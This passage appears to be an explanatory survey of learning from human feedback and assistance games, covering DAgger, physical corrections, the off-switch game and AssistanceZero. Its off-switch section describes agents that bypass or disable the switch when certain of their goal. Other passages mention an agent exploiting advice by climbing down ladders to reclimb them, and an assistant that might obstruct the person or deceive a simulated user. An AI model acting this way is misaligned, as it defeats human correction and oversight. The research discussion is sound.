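| Comments half the time, right 80% of the time | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Advise did better than reward shaping in seven of the eight comparisons. When comments were rare, reward shaping made the Pac-Man player much worse than it was alone, and the player tended to step back and forth between two squares until the ghost came near. In Frogger, larger rewards for approval could trap the player in endless loops, so the researchers had to keep those rewards small. In a larger version of Frogger with more than 33,000 states, Advise still helped, while reward shaping and two other methods made almost no difference until someone retuned their settings.

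The learner also needs an accurate estimate of how reliable its teacher is. When the simulated teacher was right 80% of the time but the learner assumed 55%, it learned almost as if it had no teacher. Assuming 100% sped up learning in these two games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overconfidence can lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare.

A more serious limitation is that the formula treats mistakes as random. This works well when the trainer is careless, but if the trainer wrongly believes that the left corridor leads to the desk, every comment will contain the same error. Ten approvals would make the robot almost certain that left is correct, and only its own experience could protect it from the mistake.

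### Demonstrations of how to recover

Someone who can do the task can also show the robot how. The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to choose the action the person chose in each situation. The course notes *Inverse RL* identify its main weakness as compounding error. The demonstrations cover only the situations the person gets into. A robot that makes a mistake ends up in a situation with no examples to follow, so it is likely to make another.

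Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step of a 100-step trip. If it can always recover immediately, it will take one wrong step per trip on average. If instead its first mistake leaves it lost for the rest of the trip, it will average about 37 wrong steps.

In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects the missing examples:

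1. Train a first policy on the person's demonstrations.
2. Let the robot act and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the person what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier examples, retrain the policy and go back to step 2.

In DAgger, the person labels the robot's own mistakes, so the robot learns how to get back on course. Ross and colleagues showed that the total error in behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the task's length. With DAgger, it grows roughly in proportion to the length, as long as the robot can recover from a single mistake and can learn to imitate the person's answers.

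DAgger was tested on a racing game in which a person supplied the correct steering for each image. When the learner trained only on the person's own laps, more laps didn't help, because they were all alike and never showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the learner stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

DAgger asks a lot of the person, who has to give the exact steering angle for a car that someone else is driving. The learner also has to make its mistakes somewhere safe. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, reduce the first burden by asking only for a direction, such as "more to the left". A neural network learns to predict these comments, including how far to move, and then adjusts each action repeatedly:

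> new action = old action + predicted correction

When Schiavi and colleagues adapt an existing policy, the adjusted actions may be unlike any that the person has commented on, so the researchers use DAgger's remedy and collect comments on the new actions. They also used the network to guide a learner that started from scratch. In a simulated billiards game, 500 to 1,000 comments cut the training needed by about a third, and simple good-or-bad scores needed five times as many labels to do the same. For a four-legged robot finding its way around obstacles, 350 to 500 comments were enough, but so were 50 to 100 demonstrations. Software supplied the labels in these comparisons, but the researchers used a real person's comments in a final test.

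### Learning from a push

A person standing next to a robot can also correct it by hand. Suppose a robot arm carrying coffee to a desk passes over a laptop, and the person pushes the arm away. A conventional controller would treat the push as a disturbance and return the arm to its original path as soon as the person let go.

In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy and colleagues instead treated the push as evidence that the robot had the wrong goal. Their robot scores each possible path by adding up features, such as its distance from the laptop and its length, with a weight for how much each one is worth. When someone pushes the arm, the robot works out what its whole path would look like if it bent smoothly in the direction of the push. It then updates the weights:

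> new weights = old weights + step size × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

Suppose the push increases the average distance from the laptop from 10 to 25 centimetres and the length of the path from 80 to 90 centimetres. With a step size of 0.02, the weight on distance rises by 0.02 × 15 = 0.3. If that weight started at zero, the robot now gives higher scores to paths that stay farther from the laptop. It immediately replans the rest of the movement with the new weights, so the person doesn't have to keep holding the arm.

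In an experiment with ten people, participants pushed the robot for less time and with less force when it learned this way than when it only yielded to the pushes.

The update can also teach the robot something the person did not intend. In the example, the weight on length also rises by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, perhaps from −1 to −0.8, so the robot gives less priority to a short path. The person wanted only to protect the laptop, but it is hard to push the arm around an object without lengthening the arm's path. In a 2018 follow-up, the same group reduced this side effect by changing only one weight for each push.

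### How this differs from preference ratings

The best-known use of human feedback, training chatbots, works on a very different timescale. A company typically shows people pairs of answers and asks which is better. It trains a reward model on a large batch of these choices, then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot towards answers that score well. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatGPT as an example.

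The reward model gives each answer a score r, and a common choice is to assume that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability:

> 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. When people choose B more often than the predicted 27%, training moves the scores closer together.

Immediate learning suits a person who is teaching a particular robot, because someone who pushes a robot arm sees the path change within seconds and can push again if the new path is wrong. A rater never sees how a particular choice changed the chatbot, but learning from ratings in batches suits a system that has to work for millions of people. Raters find it easier to compare two answers than to score one, the company can check for careless or malicious ratings before training on them, and one person's odd preference has little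 effect among thousands.

### Advice before learning starts

The feedback described so far is about one action or one path, but advice such as "keep away from the stairs" can cover thousands of situations, including ones the robot has not reached yet.

*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025) tested advice on a simulated vehicle that had to cross a frozen lake, a 12-by-12 grid in which a fifth of the squares were holes. Before the vehicle started learning, an adviser rated some squares from −2 to +2, and the method used the ratings to adjust the vehicle's chance of moving onto those squares. Each rating came with an uncertainty between 0 and 1. At 0, the rating had its full effect, and higher uncertainty kept the vehicle closer to its default of choosing each of the four directions equally often.

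The table shows how many of 10,000 attempts reached the goal, averaged over 30 runs. Without advice, the average was 698.

| Uncertainty | Advice on 10% of squares | Advice on 5% of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

Confident advice about only seven or so squares helped the learner a great deal, but the gains were not statistically significant when the uncertainty was set to 0.6 or more. The adviser was one of the researchers and could see the whole map, and the uncertainty setting did not measure how often the advice was wrong. The experiment therefore shows the effect of giving less weight to good advice, but not how a learner fares when it trusts bad advice.

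Advice that seems sensible can still do harm. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Atari game Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. In a version with no enemies, the agent learned to play well by itself. The researchers then advised it to go up whenever it was on a ladder, by raising the Q-value of going up. The agent started climbing down ladders so that it could climb them again.

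This is the same fault that made the bicycle go in circles. The rule rewarded going up but didn't penalize coming down, so it didn't have the form that Ng and colleagues had shown to be safe.

The measured harm was smaller than the story suggests. Golivand and colleagues checked the learned policies against rules for good play written by GPT-5. The agent followed all three rules with no help, with the ladder advice alone, and with reward shaping alone, but only two when it had both the advice and the shaping. In a harder version with a monkey that attacks the kangaroo, it followed only one of four rules in every condition.

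### Advice when the learner is unsure

Golivand and colleagues' own method, RAEL, waits until the agent has trouble. After each round of training, the agent plays some test games, and RAEL finds the situation in which its policy was most uncertain. It measures this by entropy:

> H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

The sum covers all the available actions. With two actions, an agent that chooses each half the time has an entropy of 0.69, while one that chooses the first 95% of the time has an entropy of 0.20. RAEL asks an expert about the most uncertain situation, up to a fixed number of questions.

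The expert names the best action and can also point out which facts about the situation matter. In Seaquest, a game about a submarine that rescues divers, the agent might ask about a moment when its oxygen is low, two divers are visible and it is facing left. The expert answers "go up" and points to the low oxygen. RAEL then stores the rule "when oxygen is low, go up", which leaves out the divers and the direction. During training, the agent follows a matching rule only some of the time, so it can still discover if the advice was wrong.

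| Help given | Share of good-play rules followed in Kangaroo with the monkey | Share followed in simplified Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 21% |
| Best action, on request | 75% | 44% |
| Best action and the relevant facts, on request | 100% | 75% |

The agent asked at most three questions in Kangaroo and five in Seaquest. The results suggest that a few well-chosen answers can help more than a rule written in advance, and that answers are more useful when they come with reasons.

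But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The advance advice was one rule about ladders, which had nothing to do with the monkey, while the answers on request dealt with the agent's difficulties. Three good rules about the monkey might have helped just as much if someone had supplied them at the start, though waiting makes it easier to know which rules to supply. The researchers also simplified both games, and they do not describe any tests with human participants.

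Advice can also come as a page of text, most of which is irrelevant at any given moment. In *Select-to-Act*, Zhang, Koziak and Guo (2026) built a learner that scores every sentence against the current situation, chooses one and follows it for the next ten steps. They tested it on a game where the player must read a document to work out which weapon beats which monster. With one monster and the sentences in random order, it won 79% of games written in natural language, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. With two monsters, the figures were 29% and 24%, so choosing the right sentence solved only part of the problem. Choosing a new sentence at every step worked noticeably worse than keeping one for a while.

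### The trainer's time

A common objection to learning from people is that they are slow and expensive, while a simulated robot can practise all night for the price of electricity. If a comment takes three seconds, the 500 to 1,000 comments in the billiards experiment would take 25 to 50 minutes, even though most people could explain the game in a sentence. The Tetris results also show that a trainer's help can stop being useful long before the learner is as good as it could become.

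A system can reduce the human effort it needs by learning a model of the trainer, as TAMER and CueLearner do. After the trainer leaves, the model can still predict their feedback on new situations. These predictions may be wrong when a situation is unlike the ones the trainer saw, so it helps to have the task's own reward to fall back on. A system can also ask fewer and better questions, as RAEL does. Reward shaping takes the least human effort, because a developer writes the potential function once.

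Using people's time to teach a system is also easier to justify when practice is dangerous or expensive. Knox and Stone give the example of a self-driving car, which should not have to hit crash barriers to learn to avoid them. When a computer can simulate a game millions of times, it may be better to let the system learn without human help.

### Concepts the learner does not have

A learner can use advice of any form only if it can represent what the person is talking about. If someone tells the coffee robot to avoid wet floors, the robot may have nothing that corresponds to "wet". Its neural network turns camera images into thousands of numbers, and none of them has to match an idea that people use. Pushing the robot away from a puddle has the same limitation. If wetness is not among the features the robot uses to score paths, the push will change the weights on other features instead.

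In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm for Explainable and Advisable AI Systems* (2022), Kambhampati and colleagues propose giving AI systems a layer of symbols they share with people. The system can still compute with its own numbers, but it also learns a vocabulary that people understand and uses it to take advice and give explanations.

For example, the person could show the robot pictures of wet and dry floors. The robot trains a classifier on its internal numbers to tell them apart, and attaches the word "wet" to the result. The person can then say "avoid wet floors", and the robot can explain a detour by saying that the corridor was wet. When they need to discuss something the vocabulary doesn't cover, they add another word. Rosie, the robot that asks to see red things when it hears the word "red", works similarly.

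In RAEL, the expert's advice about oxygen was usable only because the software already described the game with terms such as "oxygen low". Choosing such terms is difficult because they discard a lot of detail. Golivand and colleagues point out that if the kangaroo is several steps to the left of a ladder, the single term "left of ladder" covers all its possible positions and poses. The agent can't tell these apart, even if some require different actions.

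A person and a robot can also use the same word differently. If all the wet floors in the pictures were shiny, the robot may have learned that "wet" means "shiny". It will avoid a polished floor and walk through a dull puddle, while the person believes it has understood. Before relying on a new word, the person should ask the robot to pick out wet floors in places it hasn't seen before.

Some knowledge is hard to put into words. Most people can carry a full cup without spilling it, but few could say exactly how they tilt their wrist. Kambhampati and colleagues' proposal is most useful for knowledge that people can state, such as rules, goals and reasons. For a skill like carrying the cup, a demonstration or a gentle push is likely to teach a robot more than an explanation would.

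## Why would an assistant keep listening after it has been given a goal?

When someone pushed the robot arm away from the laptop, the robot treated the push as evidence about what the person wanted. An assistance game extends this idea to everything a person does, including giving the original instructions. The instruction "Book me a trip to Lisbon for under £900" gives the agent a lot of information about what the employee wants, but not all of it. The agent has a reason to keep listening because it can learn more from each later message, edit or silence.

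*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the game its best-known definition. They started with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, but saw two problems with using it to build an assistant. A robot that watches a person make coffee every morning could end up trying to get coffee for itself. A person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is also a poor teacher, because they never stop to show the robot where the spare supplies are. The researchers therefore gave the robot the fixed goal of maximising the person's reward, and made the person an active partner. Fern and colleagues had described a similar model in 2014, but it treated the person as part of the environment and so gave them no reason to teach.

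### The rules of the game

| Part of the game | Meaning | Example from the Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|
| States | The possible situations | Current fares, free rooms and bookings so far |
| The person's actions | What the person can do | Send a message, reject a hotel or do nothing |
| The agent's actions | What the agent can do | Search, ask, book or wait |
| Transition probabilities | How likely each new state is after both have acted | A room may sell out while the agent waits |
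| θ (theta) | What the person wants, which only they know | How the employee weighs money against sleep |
| Shared reward | A score that depends on the state, both actions and θ | A cheap early flight scores well only if θ favours money |
| Starting probabilities | How likely each starting state and each θ is | Most travellers like to stay near their meetings |
| Discount factor | How much later rewards count | A delay in finishing the bookings matters a little |

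Both players try to maximise the same expected total reward. The agent cannot calculate that reward exactly because it does not know θ, so it does better when it learns more about the employee. It therefore needs no separate reward for asking questions or accepting corrections.

The agent's belief is a probability for each possible θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two players can do as well as possible with policies that depend only on the current state and this belief. The agent therefore doesn't need to reread earlier messages before each step, as long as it updated its belief correctly when each one arrived.

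### How an action becomes evidence

Suppose the agent thinks the employee is equally likely to care mainly about money or mainly about sleep. It puts the £110 flight at 6 a.m. in a draft itinerary, and the employee changes it to the £250 flight at 10 a.m. If people who care about sleep make that change 80% of the time and people who care about money make it 10% of the time, the probability that this employee cares mainly about sleep becomes:

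> (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89

The employee changed only a flight, but the agent can also apply the new belief to the hotel and pass over a cheap room above a bar.

Leaving the draft alone would also have been evidence, and by the same calculation would have lowered the probability that the employee cares mainly about sleep from 50% to 18%. But the agent can draw this inference only if the employee read the draft. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what an agent learns from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. An employee who approves every draft unread would have approved this one whatever they wanted, so the agent learns nothing from the approval.

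People can also choose an action for what it will teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office supplies and a robot then makes many more. The person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, while the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, staples are worth slightly more:

| The person makes | Value | The robot then makes | Value | Total |
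|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Someone working alone would make two staples. With the robot watching, the person does better to make one of each item, giving up 0.02 to show that they value both almost equally. In the best pair of policies, the person does this whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

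The researchers also tested this in a simulation where a robot had to learn which parts of a map were valuable. They compared demonstrations that went straight to the most valuable spot with demonstrations chosen to teach the robot about the whole map. Across 500 randomly chosen goals, the robot did better after the teaching demonstrations. A robot that assumes people always act efficiently will misread a person who is trying to teach it.

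### Learning first and acting afterwards

Another approach is to learn a reward function from people and then optimise it as if it were final. Rohin Shah, Pedro Freire and colleagues compared this with assistance in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) and argued that a system which finishes learning before it acts cannot make plans that depend on later feedback. In the terms of the 2016 paper, it plays a version of the game split into a learning phase and a deployment phase. Once deployment starts, the system can learn nothing more about the reward, so it can only act on the average of the reward functions that are still plausible.

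An agent that expects further messages has more reason to keep its options open. Suppose it is booking a room for an employee, and there is a 30% chance that the client will move the last meeting. The employee will find out tomorrow. A non-refundable room costs £300 and a refundable one costs £340. If the dates change, the agent will have to book again at the same price. The non-refundable room therefore costs £300 + 0.3 × £300 = £390 on average, while the refundable room costs £340 either way. An agent that plans for tomorrow's message chooses the refundable room. An agent that expects no more messages chooses the £300 room, because nothing in its plan would lead it to cancel.

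An agent that learns while it acts can also work on other parts of the task until the employee is free to answer a question. A system with a separate learning phase has to wait for the answer or start work without it.

By acting, the agent also learns which questions could still change its choice. If a search leaves only two suitable hotels, for example, it only needs to ask about the differences between them. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites Shah and colleagues for this advantage.

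A developer could get some of these benefits by sending a two-stage system back to its learning phase whenever the person objects. The system would accept the new dates on Tuesday, but it would already have bought the non-refundable room on Monday.

### The off-switch game

An agent that is certain of its goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a small assistance game to work out when an agent would leave its off switch alone. The agent can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

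Suppose the agent thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Its options are worth:

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait for a person who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best for the agent, even though it thinks its plan is probably good, because the person will use the off switch only if the plan is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the plan could turn out good or bad.

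People make mistakes, though. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, they approve a good plan with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting is then worth:

> 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

Waiting is worth more than the 2 points from acting at once only if the person's error rate, e, is below 0.4. Someone who flips a coin has an error rate of 0.5, so waiting for them is worth only 1 point. When the possible gain and loss are equal and the agent thinks its plan is probably good, it should wait if the person is less likely to be wrong than the agent is.

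| Agent's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so offering the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. In the researchers' model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which favours waiting before important actions.

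Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allowed any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and showed that five statistics are enough to determine the agent's choice. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studied people with limited reasoning ability and found that the agent will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person values. The toddler example shows that this uncertainty is not enough on its own.

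Making the agent as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent that is more unsure than the evidence justifies is more willing to wait but produces less value, especially when it can choose from many actions. For example, a booking agent that doubted everything might ask for approval before opening an airline's website.

Their model also assumes the agent can learn about the goal only from the person's decision at the switch. The paper acknowledges that an agent with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself. A booking agent that can read the employee's emails has such a source.

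### When the agent misunderstands the person

If a Bayesian agent's prior (its starting probabilities) gives Cascais a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. The agent might treat the word "Cascais" in a message as a typing mistake. A developer can reduce this risk by reserving some probability for goals that are not on the agent's list.

The prior can also come from evidence. In *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah argues that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot can learn from what it finds there. In an interview on the podcast TalkRL, Shah imagines a robot that understands physics but has never encountered people. It sees intact vases on tables, knows they are easy to knock over, and can infer that somebody wants them unbroken. For the Lisbon trip, the agent could look at which times are free in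 the employee's calendar. But an agent that relied only on such evidence would conclude that people want everything to stay as it is, so Shah treats the result as a starting belief to combine with other evidence.

The agent also needs an accurate model of how people behave. Most versions of the game assume that the person knows what they want, but someone visiting Lisbon for the first time may choose an airport hotel and regret it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studied simulated people who were still learning their preferences by trying things. Assistance helped all four kinds of imperfect learner when the assistant had the right model of them, but an assistant that ignored that they were learning could do worse than no assistant.

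An assistant can also rely less on its model of the person. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) separates what people value from what they critically need, and argues that an AI system should protect those needs under any conceivable human behaviour. A booking agent could trade comfort against price using its best guess about what the employee prefers, but treat the security of the company card as a fixed constraint. Preparing for every conceivable behaviour can make a system too cautious, so Bajcsy and Fisac want better models of people to narrow the range of behaviours it must prepare for.

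*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) goes further by not estimating a reward function at all, because a slightly wrong one can lead an assistant to do direct harm. Its assistant instead tries to increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much their actions can affect what happens next. For the trip, that would favour refundable rooms and flexible tickets. To choose between two flexible tickets at different times, the agent would still need to know something about the employee.

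### When the agent becomes certain

The table for the off-switch game shows that an agent has less reason to wait as it becomes more confident. At 99% confidence, it will act without waiting for anyone who makes mistakes more than 1% of the time. This is harmless if the agent is right 99% of the time, but an overconfident agent will ignore people when it most needs their correction. Suppose it is right only 60% of the time and the person makes mistakes 5% of the time. Acting at once is then worth 2 and waiting is worth 5.5, but the agent calculates 9.8 for acting and 9.4 for waiting, so it acts.

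An assistant would keep listening partly because it nearly always has something left to learn. In the original game θ never changes, but real people change their minds, and an agent that allows for this will never be completely sure of the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that an agent could know exactly what a person values and still lack a fact that the person has. For example, it might know exactly how much the employee dislikes long taxi rides without knowing that the meetings are in Cascais.

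Neither point helps if the agent is wrongly confident that nothing has changed and that it has all the facts. A company should therefore keep some controls that don't depend on the agent's beliefs, such as having its bank refuse large payments without an employee's approval.

### When people act against their own interests

An employee who always books the first hotel on the list may like those hotels or may never scroll down, and each case calls for different help. An assistant cannot distinguish a person's goals from their biases by observing behaviour alone, because many combinations of the two would produce the same actions.

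On the podcast AXRP (2020), Shah described experiments in which a system tried to learn a demonstrator's reward function and biases together, with no further assumptions. It found combinations that reproduced the demonstrator's behaviour, but the reward functions were essentially arbitrary, and optimising them earned about zero true reward on average. Shah's methods therefore needed extra information.

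A person's biases can make their behaviour more informative about their goals if the system models those biases correctly, according to a 2021 study by Chan, Critch and Dragan cited in *Zero-Shot Assistance*. With the wrong model, the system infers the wrong goals. In *Zero-Shot Assistance*, the agent gives advice instead of making decisions, so the person can reject a suggestion that comes from a misunderstanding. The employee could turn down a suggestion of the first hotel on the list, though someone who never scrolls down might accept it.

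### The cost of the calculation

Finding the best policies for an assistance game can take an enormous amount of computing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed how to convert the game into a planning problem for a single decision-maker, but at each step that decision-maker has to choose a rule that sets the person's action for every possible θ. If the person has three actions and θ has ten possible values, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules to consider at each step.

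*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the person already knows θ. The planner can work out the person's response separately for each value of θ, which in this example means comparing three actions ten times. The method also allows for people who do not act perfectly rationally. More recently, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gave the first learning algorithms with proven efficiency for games that the same two players repeat many times.

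These advances still left a large gap between theory and practice. Before 2025, studies of assistance games typically used small grid worlds in which the person had at most about ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

### AssistanceZero

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan. The building area is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position can hold one of ten block types, including air. Both players share a reward of +1 for each correct change and −1 for each wrong one. The assistant can help with some jobs, such as digging the foundation, while knowing little about the plan, but it needs much more information to add the decorations.

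Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. It learned to build a house from a known plan but was almost useless when the plan was hidden. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lowered its score, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they warn that this could encourage an assistant to stop the person from working so it could place the blocks itself.

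AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by simulating possible sequences of moves and exploring the promising ones further. Such a search needs to know what will happen after each move and how good the result will be. In an assistance game, these depend on the person's next action and the hidden plan, so AssistanceZero trains one neural network to make four predictions:

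- which action the assistant should take
- how much reward will follow from the current situation
- which type of block belongs in each position
- what the person will do next

The search uses these predictions to choose actions, and the results of the games provide data for training the network further. The table shows how well the assistants worked with a simulated person on 1,000 houses they had not seen in training:

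| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | None |
| PPO, after several improvements | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Training also required a realistic simulated person. A model trained purely to maximise reward completed 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. One trained to imitate recordings of people completed only 9%, because its small errors accumulated. A model that combined imitation with search was the closest match, at 26%, and the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

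Working with the improved simulated person, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house, while two assistants based on common ways of training language models built 2.3% and 2.9%. The first predicted what the person would do next, like an autocomplete tool for code, and acted when it was confident. The second started from the same predictions and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant.

In the human study, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player, in random order. They rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5:

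| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to imitate an expert | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When the assistant built the walls one block too high, a person could break one or two of the extra blocks and it would remove the rest. Nobody had programmed a rule for this. The assistant removed the other blocks because breaking a block was strong evidence of how high the person wanted the wall.

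The result is good evidence that assistance games can work with far more goals than researchers had previously managed. But the imitation-trained assistant had only nine recorded games of expert help to learn from, and the researchers did not test an assistant trained on human preference ratings, the method used for chatbots. The people also had an exact plan in front of them, whereas an employee planning a trip may not know what they want until they see the options.

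### Assistance games for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how the same method could train a language model. The assistant's messages would be its actions, and a written task description would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that convinced the simulated user without completing the task would still score badly, because the judge has the task description. This would remove one reason for deception, if the judge is hard to fool.

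In 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues applied the game to existing language models without training them. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model list several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. It compares asking with acting by simulating the user's reply to a question and their correction to an action.

A test with ambiguous factual questions gives the clearest evidence that REVOIR plans around later feedback. In one version, the conversation ended when the assistant answered. In the other, a simulated user could correct a wrong answer. REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total when corrections were possible, because it could sometimes answer first and rely on the user to object. All the other methods in that comparison needed more. Human reviewers agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, so the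 simulation was reasonable but imperfect.

REVOIR does not yet have all the advantages of an assistance game. It looks only one step ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only when combined with another. It also cannot freely alternate between asking questions and doing part of the task, and in the household tests it had to ask all its questions before it settled on a plan. It could show the employee a draft booking and expect a correction, but it could not start on the flights while waiting to hear where the meetings are.

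## How do people and agents work together on open-ended tasks?

The people who built houses with AssistanceZero had an exact plan, so the researchers could check the result block by block. In an open-ended task, nobody can fully write down the goal, or a test of success, in advance.

Suppose the employee asks the booking agent to organise a good evening in Cascais for four clients. The agent can check the date, the number of seats and the price, but an evening that passes those checks can still be dull. The employee might remember that a client gets seasick only when the agent suggests a boat trip. Two colleagues could also disagree about whether the finished plan was any good.

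### Minecraft tasks without a score

In 2021, researchers set up a Minecraft competition to study open-ended tasks. They called it BASALT, short for "Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks". *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) describes four tasks, each with a short English description and no reward function. The organisers chose tasks for which they expected a reward to be hard to program. It is easy to write a program that checks whether a player has collected a diamond, the goal of a sister competition, but hard to write one that judges whether a new house suits the village around it.

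Teams could train their agents however they liked. The organisers gave them recordings of people doing the tasks, along with a simple program that learned by imitating those people. Human judges then read the same task descriptions as the teams and decided how well each agent had done. One reason for relying on people was that they can change their feedback as they come to understand a task better, while a reward function written at the start stays the same.

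According to *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the three winning teams used very different methods and performed about equally well overall, but their agents did well on different tasks. The contest therefore did not identify a single best method. It attracted fewer teams than the diamond competition.

The 2022 contest asked teams to adapt large pretrained models using human feedback. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) describes how the organisers turned people's judgements into a ranking with TrueSkill, which estimates each competitor's skill from the results of many matches. This method works without a built-in score because judges can compare two houses without defining what makes a house good. However, a ranking alone doesn't show whether even the best agent did the job well.

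*BEDD* (2023), a dataset of demonstrations and judgements from BASALT, points out that in most earlier tests of learning from human feedback, an agent could work out what the task was without that feedback. In BASALT, an agent needs human feedback or examples to learn both what it is supposed to do and how to do it. But people gave that input only before the agent started or after it had finished, so they could not correct it partway through, for example by telling it that the roof was too low.

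### Talking to an agent while it plays

Later agents can take instructions during a game. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D video games. It takes the screen as input and produces keyboard and mouse actions. The agent is built on a Gemini language model, and at any step it can also write private reasoning or send the player a message.

SIMA 2 can confirm a request, report its progress, say when it has finished, and ask a question when a request is ambiguous. In the space exploration game No Man's Sky, a user asked it to look at some egg-shaped objects and find out what they were made of. It confirmed the request, went to one of the objects, read the text on the screen and reported that they appeared to be plants containing carbon.

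Users can give the agent instructions with several steps, or draw on an image of the game to mark a place, path or object. A sketch helps when the person knows what they want but can't easily describe it. For example, someone designing a garden could draw a path more easily than describe it in words.

Teaching SIMA 2 to talk took extra data, because recordings of people playing contain their actions but not their reasoning or conversation. In some recordings, one person gave live instructions while another controlled the character, but these still lacked the player's side of the conversation. The researchers therefore had a larger Gemini model take a relatively small set of good recordings and add reasoning and messages consistent with what was on the screen. SIMA 2 learned to report its work mainly from these added messages.

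The researchers gave examples of these conversations, but they mainly measured whether the agent completed its tasks. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to human players in the games it had trained on. Many of the tasks were small and concrete, such as gathering wood, and some had time limits as short as three seconds. Even so, the researchers could not always write a program to detect success. When they couldn't, they had five people independently rate each video, because raters did not always agree.

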